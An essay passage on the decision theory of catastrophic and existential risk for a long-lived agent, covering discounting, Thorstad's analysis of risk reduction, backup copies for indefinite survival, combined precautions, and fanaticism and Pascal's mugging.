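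The same issue arises for reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn from rewards by trial and error. Designers usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number below one. Fedus and colleagues read γ as the chance of surviving each step, so a γ of 0.99 amounts to a firm belief that the hazard is 1% per step. Their agent learns values under several γs at once and combines them to approximate Sozou's curve.

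An agent may also be unsure what δ should be. In his work on climate change, Weitzman noted that even a tiny probability of a δ near zero can make expected losses very large. Suppose the 100,000-year agent is 99% confident that its δ should be 1% and 1% confident that it should be zero. If it averages the value of its future over both views, its limit for the wall is 8.3%, nearly as high as if it were sure that δ should be zero.

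That calculation assumes a good year *now* counts equally on both views. If the agent's *whole future* counts equally instead, the limit is only 0.1%. Survival gives the agent evidence about its hazard, but it doesn't settle which δ is right or which of these scales to use. The agent therefore has much less reason to accept the 8.3% than the results about uncertain hazards.

### Lowering the risk for one century

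Many precautions, such as a truce, lower the danger only for a while, whereas a perfect wall would protect the agent for as long as it lives. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord to reach a surprising result about temporary precautions. The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk, r, of catastrophe. It also assumes that every catastrophe is extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards.

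Humanity survives i centuries with probability (1 − r)^i. Counting only the centuries that humanity survives, the expected value of the future is

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

Suppose some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. Humanity has to survive this century to reach any later one, so every term in the sum contains this century's chance of survival. Replacing 1 − r with 1 − (1 − f)r in each term raises the total to v(1 − (1 − f)r)/r, a gain of f × v whatever the value of r.

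For example, if the risk r is 20% per century, halving it for this century saves the future in ten cases out of 100, and that future is worth five centuries on average. If r is 2%, halving it for this century saves the future in one case out of 100, but that future is worth 50 centuries on average. The expected gain in both cases is half a century's value.

The result holds for a single agent with constant hazards and no pure time preference. Removing every danger for one year is worth one good year to this agent, whether it expects to live 50 years or 100,000. This is also why the limit for a perfect wall equals the share of each year's danger that the wall removes.

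Thorstad directs the argument at people who think existential risk is very high and conclude that reducing it has astronomical value. Ord, for instance, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In the simple model, cutting risk by a given proportion is worth no more when the risk is high, and even removing this century's risk entirely adds only the value of one century. Thorstad adds that anyone who wants to discount the far future can appeal to high risk without relying on pure time preference.

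Changing the assumptions can make the action more valuable, but it usually raises the value more for those who think the risk is low. If the action cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, the gain is that cut times v/r, so one percentage point is worth ten times as much at a risk of 2% as at 20%. If the nth century is worth n times as much as this one, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half of this century's value when the risk is 20% and 50 times this century's value when it is 0.2%. If the nth century is worth n² times as much, the same cut is worth 4.5 times this century's value at 20% and about 50,000 times at 0.2%.

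Thorstad also considers an action that lowers the risk r in every future century by the same fraction f. The gain is f/(1 − f) × v/r, where v is the value of one century. With a risk of 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries.

Uncertainty about r does not support the pessimist's case either, as long as the risk is constant and the action cuts it by the same fraction however large it is. The action is worth f × v whether the world is dangerous or safe, so it is also worth f × v to someone who doesn't know which it is.

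### If the danger will pass

The argument changes if the risk is high now but will later be low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that technological civilisations either learn to control their new powers or destroy themselves. If the hypothesis is true, an action that helps humanity through the dangerous period also protects the long and safe future after it.

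The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%, in centuries of present value, if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

With a constant risk, the same cut is worth 0.1 centuries. The difference is large only if the period of danger is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same daily chance for a year. Someone who expects a long and happy life after the weekend should do a great deal to survive it. The other person will almost certainly die within the year whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

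Short periods of danger are ordinary for a single agent. Suppose the 100,000-year agent has a 20% chance of dying this year in a war that will then be over. Cutting that chance by a tenth, to 18%, adds about 2,000 years to its expected life. If the war went on forever at the same risk, the same cut in this year's danger would add only a tenth of a year.

It is harder to say whether humanity's danger will pass. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds their argument short on detail and doubts that the likely improvements would be large enough. Greater international unity, for example, would make countries care about the whole world's safety. But some countries already contain over 5% of the world's population, so unity could make the risk at most about 20 times as important to them. Lowering the risk from 20% to 0.01% requires dividing it by 2,000.

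Thorstad considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument among the best. As people become richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should put more labour and research into safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists blame technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the best amount on safety, which Thorstad doubts for several reasons.

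Others hope that settling other planets will protect us. It would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only about one in 10,000 per century. A laboratory-made plague or a hostile artificial intelligence might reach the settlers too. Colonies many light years apart might be safer, but Thorstad thinks it will be many millennia before they exist.

He leaves aside the argument that artificial intelligence might end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under one entity able to manage its risks. That omission matters because a forceful reply to *The discount rate is not zero* uses this idea. The essay assumes that the yearly risk will settle at one in 10,000 after two centuries, and calculates that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years. One reader answered that artificial intelligence, cheap detection of pathogens and enforceable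 treaties could bring the risk close to zero for good. The reader argued that if the chance of reaching such a state is more than one half, life expectancy is very long whatever happens otherwise. Another reader doubted that well-behaved AI systems would stop hostile ones so reliably, and thought that hostile systems alone might leave a risk of 1% to 5% per century.

Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that the danger will soon pass, but they don't show that an early end to it is extremely unlikely. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards, and nine chances in ten that it stays at 20%. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 16 centuries on average, or 160 times as much as if the danger were certain to continue. The value stays close to the simple model's only if we are very confident that no such safe period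 is coming.

### Individual deaths and extinction

A civilisation can outlive all its members, so its background hazard differs from the rate at which they die. In Growiec and Prettner's model, each person has a constant chance m of dying individually in any period, and everyone has a constant chance M of dying together. A purely selfish person discounts the future at about m + M and has no reason to distinguish between the two risks. A person who values the welfare of a whole line of descendants discounts it at about m + M − b, where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, this rate is about M.

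Suppose m, the annual risk of dying from ordinary causes, is 1.25%, which alone would give a life expectancy of 80 years, and M, the annual risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, is 0.1%. A selfish person then discounts the future at about 1.35% a year, and the head of a stable family at 0.1%. If they learn that M is actually 1.1%, their rates rise to about 2.35% and 1.1%. The family head's rate rises elevenfold because having more children does not protect a family against a catastrophe that kills everyone.

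Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who become aware of extinction risk will grow more impatient and have less incentive to prevent it. They suggest this helps explain why societies spend too little on preventing pandemics, climate change and dangers from artificial intelligence. They infer the weaker incentive from the higher discount rate, since nobody in the model chooses how much to spend on prevention.

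The inference is sound for investments that leave the risk unchanged, such as a library or a railway. Prevention is different because it does more good when the danger it prevents is greater. If the 100,000-year agent's background hazard rises tenfold, its limit for the wall falls from 9% to 1%. If the attack itself becomes ten times as likely, the limit rises from 9% to 50%, even though the effective discount rate goes up in both cases. A higher risk of extinction therefore weakens the case for guarding against other dangers but strengthens the case for a measure that would remove that risk.

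Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for measures that people believe will work. That exception usually applies when someone is deciding whether to pay for a precaution, since few people would buy one they expected to fail. Their conclusion is more convincing for a measure that lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points for a single century, because by Thorstad's calculation such a measure loses value as the total risk rises.

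Their account also has trouble explaining why societies spend so little now. They say that governments largely behave as if M were about zero. If so, the fear of extinction cannot be what makes governments impatient today. Thorstad mentions a simpler cause. Even the largest countries would bear only a fraction of the loss from a global catastrophe, and each would prefer the others to pay for preventing it. Frequent elections further discourage spending. A single agent guarding its own life would bear the whole loss and could not leave prevention to others.

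## Small risks added up over time and across threats

An agent that faces a constant risk of death will eventually die, so the 100,000-year agent would still be certain to die even if it eliminated the risk of the attack. To have any chance of living forever, it has to keep making its life safer.

### How fast the risk has to fall

Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the hazards in successive years. The chance of surviving every year is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…. If every hazard is below 1, this product is above zero exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite.

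If the sum is infinite, the product is zero, because 1 − h is never larger than exp(−h) and the product is therefore at most exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)), which is zero. If the sum is finite, then from some year onwards the remaining hazards add up to a number s that is less than one. The chance that a catastrophe occurs in any of those remaining years is at most s. An agent that reaches that year therefore has a chance of at least 1 − s of surviving all the remaining hazards, and it has some chance of reaching that year.

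The table compares three agents that all start with a 1% hazard.

| Hazard in year t | Sum of all the hazards | Chance of surviving a million years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | infinite | practically zero | zero |
| 1% divided by t | infinite | 87% | zero |
| 1% divided by t² | 1.6% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

The agent in the middle row has about a 10% chance of surviving for 10^100 years, but its chance of survival keeps falling towards zero after that.

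Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, analyses the survival of anything from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation. He expresses the total risk of an endless future as the number of years at the first year's risk that would be equally dangerous. If the risk falls by 40% every year, an endless future is only as dangerous as two and a half years at the first year's risk.

Eubanks sees two ways to reduce the hazard, which he calls being smart and being many. A single agent has to predict its surroundings better and better to avoid whatever would kill it. An agent with copies can survive with worse predictions, provided that the survival of any copy counts as its own. It is debatable whether a person is more like a tax record, which a backup saves, or an original oil painting, which it doesn't.

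### How many copies are enough

Suppose that each copy has a probability q of perishing in any period, independently of the others, and that the agent replaces any losses before the next period begins. The chance of losing all N copies in one period is then q^N. If N stays fixed, this risk stays constant, so the agent can live for a very long time but not for ever. Eubanks shows that adding one copy per period gives the agent a chance of surviving for ever. Even if q is one half and the agent starts with a single copy, that chance is 29%.

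Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, prove that much slower growth will do. Let the number of copies in period t be the logarithm of t to some base a. The hazard in that period is then

q^(log_a t) = t^(log_a q).

The two sides are equal because both have the base-a logarithm (log_a t) × (log_a q). Since q is below one, the exponent log_a q is negative, and the hazard falls as a power of time. The hazards summed over all periods are finite exactly when this exponent is below −1, which means a is less than 1/q. A larger base adds copies too slowly to keep the sum finite.

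If q is 0.1, any base below 10 works. With base 5, the hazard falls as t^(−1.43), and the logarithm of a million is 8.6, so the agent needs about nine copies after a million periods. The formula fails in the first period because the logarithm of 1 is zero, and an agent with no copies is already dead. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that rounding the formula or adding a constant does not affect whether the sum is finite, so the agent can round the logarithm down and add one.

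| Periods | Copies | Chance of losing them all in one period | Sum of the hazards over these periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 5 to 24 | 2 | 1% | 0.2 |
| 25 to 124 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 125 to 624 | 4 | 0.01% | 0.05 |
| 390,625 to 1,953,124 | 9 | 1 in a billion | 0.0016 |

Each extra copy serves five times as long as the one before, but it makes every period ten times as safe. The total hazard within each step is therefore half that of the step before, and the sum over all time is 0.8. This gives the agent about a 44% chance of surviving for ever. With base 10, each step would last ten times as long as the previous one, so the sum would grow without limit and the agent would eventually die.

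Half of the danger comes in the first four periods, so the constant matters a lot in practice. An agent that always keeps two more copies than the table requires, starting with three instead of one, has a 99.2% chance of surviving forever. It needs only 11 copies after a million periods.

The agent needs only a few copies at a time, but it must keep replacing them. At q = 0.1, an agent following the table makes about 850,000 replacements in the first million periods. Sandberg and Armstrong give the long-run copying rate as 1/q, apparently by mistake. If a tenth of the copies perish in each period, the survivors have to multiply by a factor of 1/(1 − q), so each has to produce a ninth of a new copy on average. This rate is still bounded, which is all their argument requires.

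An agent needs fewer copies if each one is safer. If q falls in proportion to 1/t, a single backup is enough, because the chance of losing both copies in the same period then falls in proportion to 1/t².

### When copies fail together

This argument assumes that the copies perish independently. Sandberg and Armstrong admit that this is very hard to arrange, but they show that the argument can still hold with some correlation. Suppose half of the copies sit in one building and always share one fate, so they protect the agent no better than a single copy. The agent then needs 16 copies to be as safe as with nine independent ones. Even if it had to square the number of copies, it would need only 81. Endless survival remains possible as long as adding copies can bring the chance of losing them all as close to zero as the agent likes.

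Correlation also makes slow repairs dangerous. A review of research on data storage, *correlated failures* (2021), describes a system that can recover a file after losing any four of its pieces. Because failures cluster, an operator who waits until three pieces have failed is likely to lose a fourth and a fifth before the repair is complete. The operator should therefore start repairs after the first failure, even though waiting for three would seem safe if failures were independent.

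Distance alone doesn't make the risks to copies independent if they all behave the same way. Eubanks imagines creatures that feed on every odd-numbered turn, which is safe until turn 999, when feeding kills them. Identical creatures would all die on that turn wherever they lived. Any that happen to skip feeding on that turn survive and multiply until turn 2,997, when feeding is next fatal. An agent that wants its copies to share its aims and habits may not want this kind of variety.

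A common-mode risk is a risk of losing all the copies at once, and Sandberg and Armstrong expect such risks to dominate in practice. If q is 0.1 and there is also a common-mode risk of one in a million per period, six copies give an expected life of 500,000 periods, seven give 909,000 and nine give 999,000. Adding more copies can never raise the expected life above a million periods. If the common-mode risk never falls towards zero, the agent will eventually die, just as it would with a single body.

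Some common-mode risks come from the copying system, which might fail to detect a loss or restore a faulty copy. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest running several independent copying systems, with a higher system to replace any that fail, and adding more levels very slowly. This doesn't protect against outside dangers, such as Eubanks's example of a giant comet, which would defeat any scheme that kept all its copies on one planet. Even copies spread among the stars depend on matter remaining stable enough to store information.

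For the 100,000-year agent, the attack might be a common-mode risk, meaning one that would destroy all its copies at once. Suppose the agent keeps one backup far away, each copy has a one in 100,000 chance of a fatal accident each year, and the agent can replace a lost copy before the next year. The chance that accidents destroy both copies in the same year is then one in ten billion. If the attack is a common-mode risk, the backup raises the agent's life expectancy from 90,900 years to almost a million. A perfect wall without the backup would have added only 9,100 years, so the backup is a far better first precaution. Once the agent has the backup, the attack is almost the only danger left, and the limit for the wall rises from 9% of yearly welfare to 99.99%.

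More copies can also make an attack more likely. Sandberg and Armstrong mention that terrorists might find a large collection of backups tempting. Suppose that each copy adds one in a million to the yearly chance of an attack that destroys them all, while q is 0.1 a year. The total hazard is lowest with six copies, at about seven in a million a year. A seventh copy would add slightly more risk of attack than it removed from other causes.

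### Whether eventual disaster is a reason to hurry

In ten cases out of 11, something else will kill the 100,000-year agent without a backup before a standing threat does. The agent therefore can't justify protecting itself now by assuming that the threatened disaster is almost sure to reach it eventually.

If nothing else could kill the agent, the attack would have a 99% chance of coming within 4.6 million years. Even that is no reason to build the wall in this century rather than the next. The choice depends on what might happen in the meantime and how much the delay would save.

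Let V be the value of the agent's future with a perfect wall, and C the cost of building the wall now. Let C_D be the cost of building it after D years, reduced to allow for the chance that the agent dies before paying and for any pure time preference. The chance of an attack during the delay is 1 − exp(−μD), or about μD if it is small. If the delay is short compared with the agent's life, building now is worth V − C and waiting is worth about V − μDV − C_D. Waiting is therefore better when

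C − C_D > μDV.

With μ at one in a million, a delay of 100 years puts one ten-thousandth of the future at risk. For the 100,000-year agent with no pure time preference, that is an expected loss of ten good years. Suppose building the wall would take the equivalent of 5,000 good years from the agent today, or 4,950 in a century. The wall is worth building because it would add 9,100 years to the agent's life on average. But the agent should wait, because the delay saves about 50 years, which is more than the expected loss of ten.

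If the number of good years the agent must give up to build the wall falls by 1% a year, it should wait much longer. Each year of delay risks μV, or about 36 days of life, but saves more than that until the wall requires only about ten good years, after roughly 620 years. By then the agent will have run a 0.06% risk of attack, equivalent to 62 years of life, and saved about 4,990 good years. It should then build the wall, because further delays would save less than they risked.

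If neither the cost of the wall nor the hazard will change, however, the agent should build the wall at once or not at all. Delay helps only if the agent dies before building it, and for any wall worth building, that expected benefit is smaller than the risk of going without the wall in the meantime.

Delay is also a mistake when the immediate danger is high. An agent with a 20% chance of dying in a war this year could lose up to a fifth of its expected future by waiting until next year to protect itself.

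Uncertainty about the hazard can matter almost as much. Suppose the 100,000-year agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the attack's hazard is one in a thousand a year. The expected loss from waiting a century then rises from ten good years to about 105, so the agent should no longer wait to save 50 good years. The agent may have little evidence for the 1% estimate that changes its decision.

An agent that hopes to live for ever can also add copies gradually. Under the schedule for copies, it needs its second in period 5 but can leave the ninth until period 390,625.

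### Why several threats have to be judged together

An agent usually faces more than one threat. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that it can be a mistake to evaluate each precaution separately and buy every one whose benefit exceeds its cost. They use "catastrophe" for events such as epidemics, which may leave a society alive but permanently poorer.

In their simplest example, a society consumes one unit today and would consume one unit later if no disaster struck. Two disasters will certainly strike in between unless the society averts them, and each would halve later consumption. Averting each one costs 35% of consumption both now and later. Welfare in each period is minus one divided by consumption, so a loss lowers welfare more when the society is already poor.

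| Disasters averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

The society would pay up to 40% of its consumption to avert either disaster if it did not avert the other. If each precaution cost 35%, each would therefore be worth buying when judged alone, but the society should buy only one. After paying 40% to avert the first disaster, it would pay at most a third of its remaining consumption to avert the second.

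If only one disaster threatened the society, averting it would be worth just 33%, so the society should let it happen. The second disaster raises the value of averting the first because it would leave the society poorer and less able to bear another loss. With fatal dangers, a second threat lowers the value of averting the first, as in the earlier example of competing causes of death.

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, disasters strike repeatedly and at random, and the society can choose any combination of precautions. Suppose averting disaster i is worth a fraction wᵢ of consumption and costs a fraction τᵢ. Let η measure how sharply the value of extra consumption rises as consumption falls, with η = 2 for the welfare function in the example. Martin and Pindyck define

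Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1 − η) − 1 and Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1 − η) − 1.

The society should avert the set of disasters that maximises the ratio of one plus the sum of their benefits (B) to the product of their cost factors (1 + K).

Averting threats in order of seriousness can therefore give the wrong answer. In another of their examples, averting the first disaster is worth half of consumption and costs a third. Averting each of two others is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. With η = 2, doing nothing scores 1, averting only the first disaster scores 1.33, and averting all three scores 1.37. Averting only the two smaller ones is best, with a score of 1.41.

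Enough small threats can cause the same problem. Suppose a society faces many independent disasters, and averting each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. It should avert 17 if η is 2, but only 6 if η is 4.

Martin and Pindyck also applied their rule to seven real dangers, using what they call very rough numbers. Averting each one on its own was worth more than it cost. But with η = 2, they found that society should avert an epidemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With η = 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The numbers are too speculative to guide policy, but the results show how strongly the choice can depend on attitudes to loss.

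The ordinary test still works if the precautions are small even in total. In their model, it also works if utility is the logarithm of consumption, because giving up a given fraction of consumption then lowers utility by the same amount however much the society consumes. Otherwise the society has to compare combinations of precautions, and 20 threats allow more than a million. It can first rule out any precaution that costs more than it is worth on its own, because in their model such a precaution is never part of the best combination.

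That shortcut fails for an agent whose own life is at stake. Suppose an agent with no pure time preference faces a background hazard and two separate fatal threats, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing it each year. It can remove either threat by giving up 40% of whatever yearly welfare it has left. Its future is worth 333,000 good years with no protection, 300,000 if it removes one threat and 360,000 if it removes both. The agent should therefore remove both threats, even though removing only one would leave it worse off than removing neither.

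## Probabilities too small or too uncertain to act on

So far, the agent has weighed each threat by multiplying its probability by what it would destroy. By this measure, the agent can usually ignore extremely improbable threats. Suppose the 100,000-year agent faces a one-off attack with a probability of 10^−20, or one in a hundred billion billion. Preventing it is worth 10^−20 of the agent's future, or about 32 billionths of a second of life. If the attack had that probability every year, preventing it would be worth at most one part in 10^15 of each year's welfare.

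The agent should give up most of its welfare to stop such an attack only if it cares about something far larger than its own life. Suppose a stranger tells the agent that the attack would also wipe out a civilisation with 10^30 good years ahead of it, and the agent values those years as much as its own. Defences that would stop the attack would take 90% of the agent's welfare for the rest of its life, or 90,000 good years. The attack still has a probability of only 10^−20, but the expected loss is now ten billion good years. An agent that maximises expected utility should build the defences, although they will almost certainly achieve nothing.

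Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain or loss outweighs any moderate one that is certain. Most people find it absurd, but it follows from premises that many of them accept.

### How expected utility leads to fanaticism

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will use magic tomorrow to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, so the deal has an expected net gain of nearly 100 days, and he hands the wallet over.

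Pascal loses his wallet because he accepts four premises.

1. He should choose the option with the highest expected utility.
2. His utility has no upper limit, so for any good outcome there is another that is a quadrillion times as good.
3. The mugger's story has a probability above zero.
4. That probability does not fall as fast as the promised reward rises.

Together, these mean that some promise is large enough for Pascal to give up anything he owns in exchange. The same reasoning applies to losses if they are also unlimited.

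Denying the third premise requires complete certainty that the mugger is lying, which is hard to justify on any evidence. The fourth is easier to doubt. Before he mentions magic, the mugger offers to repay 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, and Pascal answers that the mugger is much less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100. If every tenfold rise in the claimed stakes made a claim more than ten times less credible, raising the stakes would only weaken the mugger's case. This is reasonable for money because few people have that much. It is less clear that credibility must keep falling so quickly however high the stakes go. A stranger who claims that 10^40 years are at stake need not be ten billion times less credible than one who claims 10^30, and may be no more likely to be lying.

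Paying the stranger might also cause the disaster instead of preventing it. The two possibilities cancel out only if they are almost exactly equally likely. If paying has a 10^−20 chance of saving the civilisation and nine-tenths of that chance of destroying it, paying still saves a billion good years on average.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger makes his argument without appealing to magic. He asks for a pint of beer and cites plausible facts about humanity's long future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

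### Fanaticism without expected utility

Giving up the first premise does not solve the problem. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a dying man who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the man has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of living 10^50,000 more years, and he dies that night.

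The same reasoning applies to threats. If the agent would give up 90% of its welfare to prevent the certain loss of a million good years, it should presumably give up as much to prevent a 99.9% chance of losing ten million. About 46,000 such steps bring the probability down to 10^−20.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has one of three unpleasant results. Under a reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, the man should accept every swap the devil offers. Under a timid theory, he may refuse at some point, even though the next swap would lower his chances only slightly and he could name any finite reward. The third result is that transitivity fails, where transitivity is the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

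Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that we should accept the fanatical conclusion in moral decisions. It gives little weight to the feeling that this conclusion is absurd, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one experiment, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling, but it doesn't show that the feeling is wrong about a probability of 10^−20.

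His stronger argument relies on a principle he calls Scale Independence. If one gamble is better than another, it should still be better when we multiply the value of every outcome in both by the same positive number. Suppose a 10^−20 chance of a prize, however large, is never better than one good year for certain. By Scale Independence, it is never better than one good second for certain either. Then there must be two probabilities between certainty and 10^−20, as close together as we like, such that any prize at the higher probability is at least as good as every prize at the lower one. A slightly higher chance of a second of happiness would be at least as good as a slightly lower chance of saving a galaxy. Opponents of fanaticism must accept this conclusion or reject Scale Independence.

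Fanaticism has serious problems of its own, one of which comes from the St Petersburg gamble. The gamble pays 2 units of utility with probability one half, 4 with probability one quarter, 8 with probability one eighth, and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite even though every prize is finite. Someone who has just played would therefore want to give back their winnings and play again, however much they had won. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory ranks some gamble above all of its own outcomes, unless the theory denies that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens, which is even harder to deny.

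They also show that, with a few weak assumptions, a reckless agent will prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. This matters for agents that hope to survive forever by adding backup copies. A reckless agent would give up 100,000 certain years of life for a 1 in 10^100 chance of living forever.

An agent with unlimited stakes may even have no expected utility to maximise. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, uses the Pasadena game, which yields 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected value is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, a series that can reach any total, depending on the order in which we add the terms. The game therefore has no defined expected value, and if there is any chance that someone will play it in the future, neither does the future as a whole. Wilkinson argues that a more realistic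 model of humanity's prospects has the same flaw, so the problem remains even if one reasonably denies that anyone might play the game. He proposes extending expected value theory to repair it.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. The French naturalist Buffon later proposed a threshold of one in 10,000. This was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the next day, and such men ignored it. But a man who faces that risk every day for ten years has about a 30% chance of dying in that time.

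The rule of ignoring probabilities below a threshold is more dangerous for agents with longer lives. With a threshold of one in a million, an agent that considers each year separately will ignore a fatal attack with a yearly chance of one in a hundred million. Over a hundred million years, the attack has a 63% chance of killing the agent if nothing else does. If the agent's other dangers alone gave it an expected life of a hundred million years, the risk of attack would halve that. A perfect wall would then be worth up to half of the agent's yearly welfare, but the agent would spend nothing on one because it ignores the risk.

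An agent can bring any threat below the threshold by dividing it finely enough, including an attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening this century, so the weakness that a shorter period reveals is not specific to the example.

| How the agent divides the threat | Chance of each part | Would it act, with a threshold of one in a million? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole century | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
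| Each year | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| Each day | 1 in 37 million | No |
| Each day, for each of 100 possible attackers | 1 in 3.7 billion | No |

*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay that defends thresholds, illustrates the same problem with the example of seatbelts. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death. A driver who ignored any risk below one in a hundred million and reconsidered every mile would never wear a seatbelt. The essay recommends adding up the risk first and then applying the threshold to a general policy, such as always wearing a seatbelt. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about one in 100, which no sensible threshold would exclude.

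This works well for the 100,000-year agent. An attack with a yearly chance of one in a hundred million has about a 0.1% chance of killing the agent during its life, so the agent should take it seriously. An attack with a yearly chance of 10^−20 has a lifetime chance of only 10^−15, so the agent can still ignore it.

The agent also has to decide which threats to add together. A sensible approach is to add up only those that a single precaution would prevent for as long as it lasts. Suppose the agent can imagine 10^15 different stories like the stranger's, each with a probability of 10^−20. The chance that one of them is true is about one in 100,000, and a wall that stopped all 10^15 attacks would address that whole risk. Paying one stranger would address a risk of only 10^−20, so the combined risk doesn't by itself justify paying every stranger.

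Ignoring probabilities below a threshold causes other problems even if the agent adds up risks carefully. Suppose the threshold is one in 100,000. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 can still outweigh any certain sacrifice if the stakes have no limit, and this is hardly less fanatical. The essay suggests letting the weight of a probability fall smoothly to zero at the threshold. That removes the sudden jump, but a large enough stake can still outweigh everything else whenever the weight is above zero.

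Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes how an agent becomes indifferent, below the threshold, between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of something bad and the same risk of something much worse. The agent with the one-in-a-million threshold would not even close an open gate to cut a risk from one in ten million to one in ten billion. It could use ignored probabilities to break ties, but it would still leave the gate open if closing it took the slightest effort.

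In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) argues that people who ignore small probabilities are open to exploitation because they violate Independence, the principle that if one option is better than another, mixing both with the same chance of some third outcome does not reverse their order. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a war next year, and an agent without a wall would have a one-in-10,000 chance of dying in it. The overall risk is one in ten million, which is below the agent's threshold, so it ignores the risk and sells its wall for very little. If war breaks out, the risk rises above the threshold, and the agent will give up as much as ten years of life to get back a wall it could have kept. Kosonen considers several ways for such agents to protect themselves, but concludes that the problem makes probability discounting much less plausible.

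The philosopher Nicholas Smith also offers a more practical argument for ignoring small probabilities. No one can calculate with unlimited precision, he argues, so any decision rule has to allow a margin of error. Wilkinson replies that a rule to ignore probabilities below some value ε would need a margin too, which would let us ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all of them. Smith's preferred version also sets the threshold below the least likely outcome in any decision with finitely many outcomes, so it does not let an agent dismiss the stranger's claim. A threshold makes more sense as a way to save effort, because an agent cannot investigate every imaginable threat, and most that seem extremely unlikely are not worth the time.

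### Limits on utility

If utility has an upper limit, the stranger cannot keep raising the stakes. Suppose all possible good years together are worth at most a million times as much as the agent's own future. Preventing a 10^−20 chance of losing them is then worth at most 10^−14 of that future. But the limit has to be fairly low. If it were 10^25 good years, preventing the same threat would be worth 100,000 good years, which is more than the stranger asks for.

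A low ceiling on the value of a life makes an agent strangely reluctant to take risks for great benefits. Under the earlier ceiling, where the first 1,000 years supply 63% of the maximum value, an agent sure of living 10,000 years already has 99.995% of it. The agent would refuse a one-in-10,000 risk of immediate death in exchange for a life of a million years, or of any greater length.

Beckstead and Thomas give a starker example. Suppose the value of 10^10 years of happy life is extremely close to the limit. You face a fair coin flip that gives you 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. You could raise the prize on heads to 10^80 happy years by accepting one extra second of misery on tails. If the limit is low enough, you should turn down the extra years to avoid the extra second, though most of us would surely want the years.

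A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to accept, since the millionth year of torture seems almost as bad as the first. An agent near that limit would have very little more to lose, so it might accept a high chance of a vastly longer period of torture in exchange for a slightly better chance of avoiding torture altogether.

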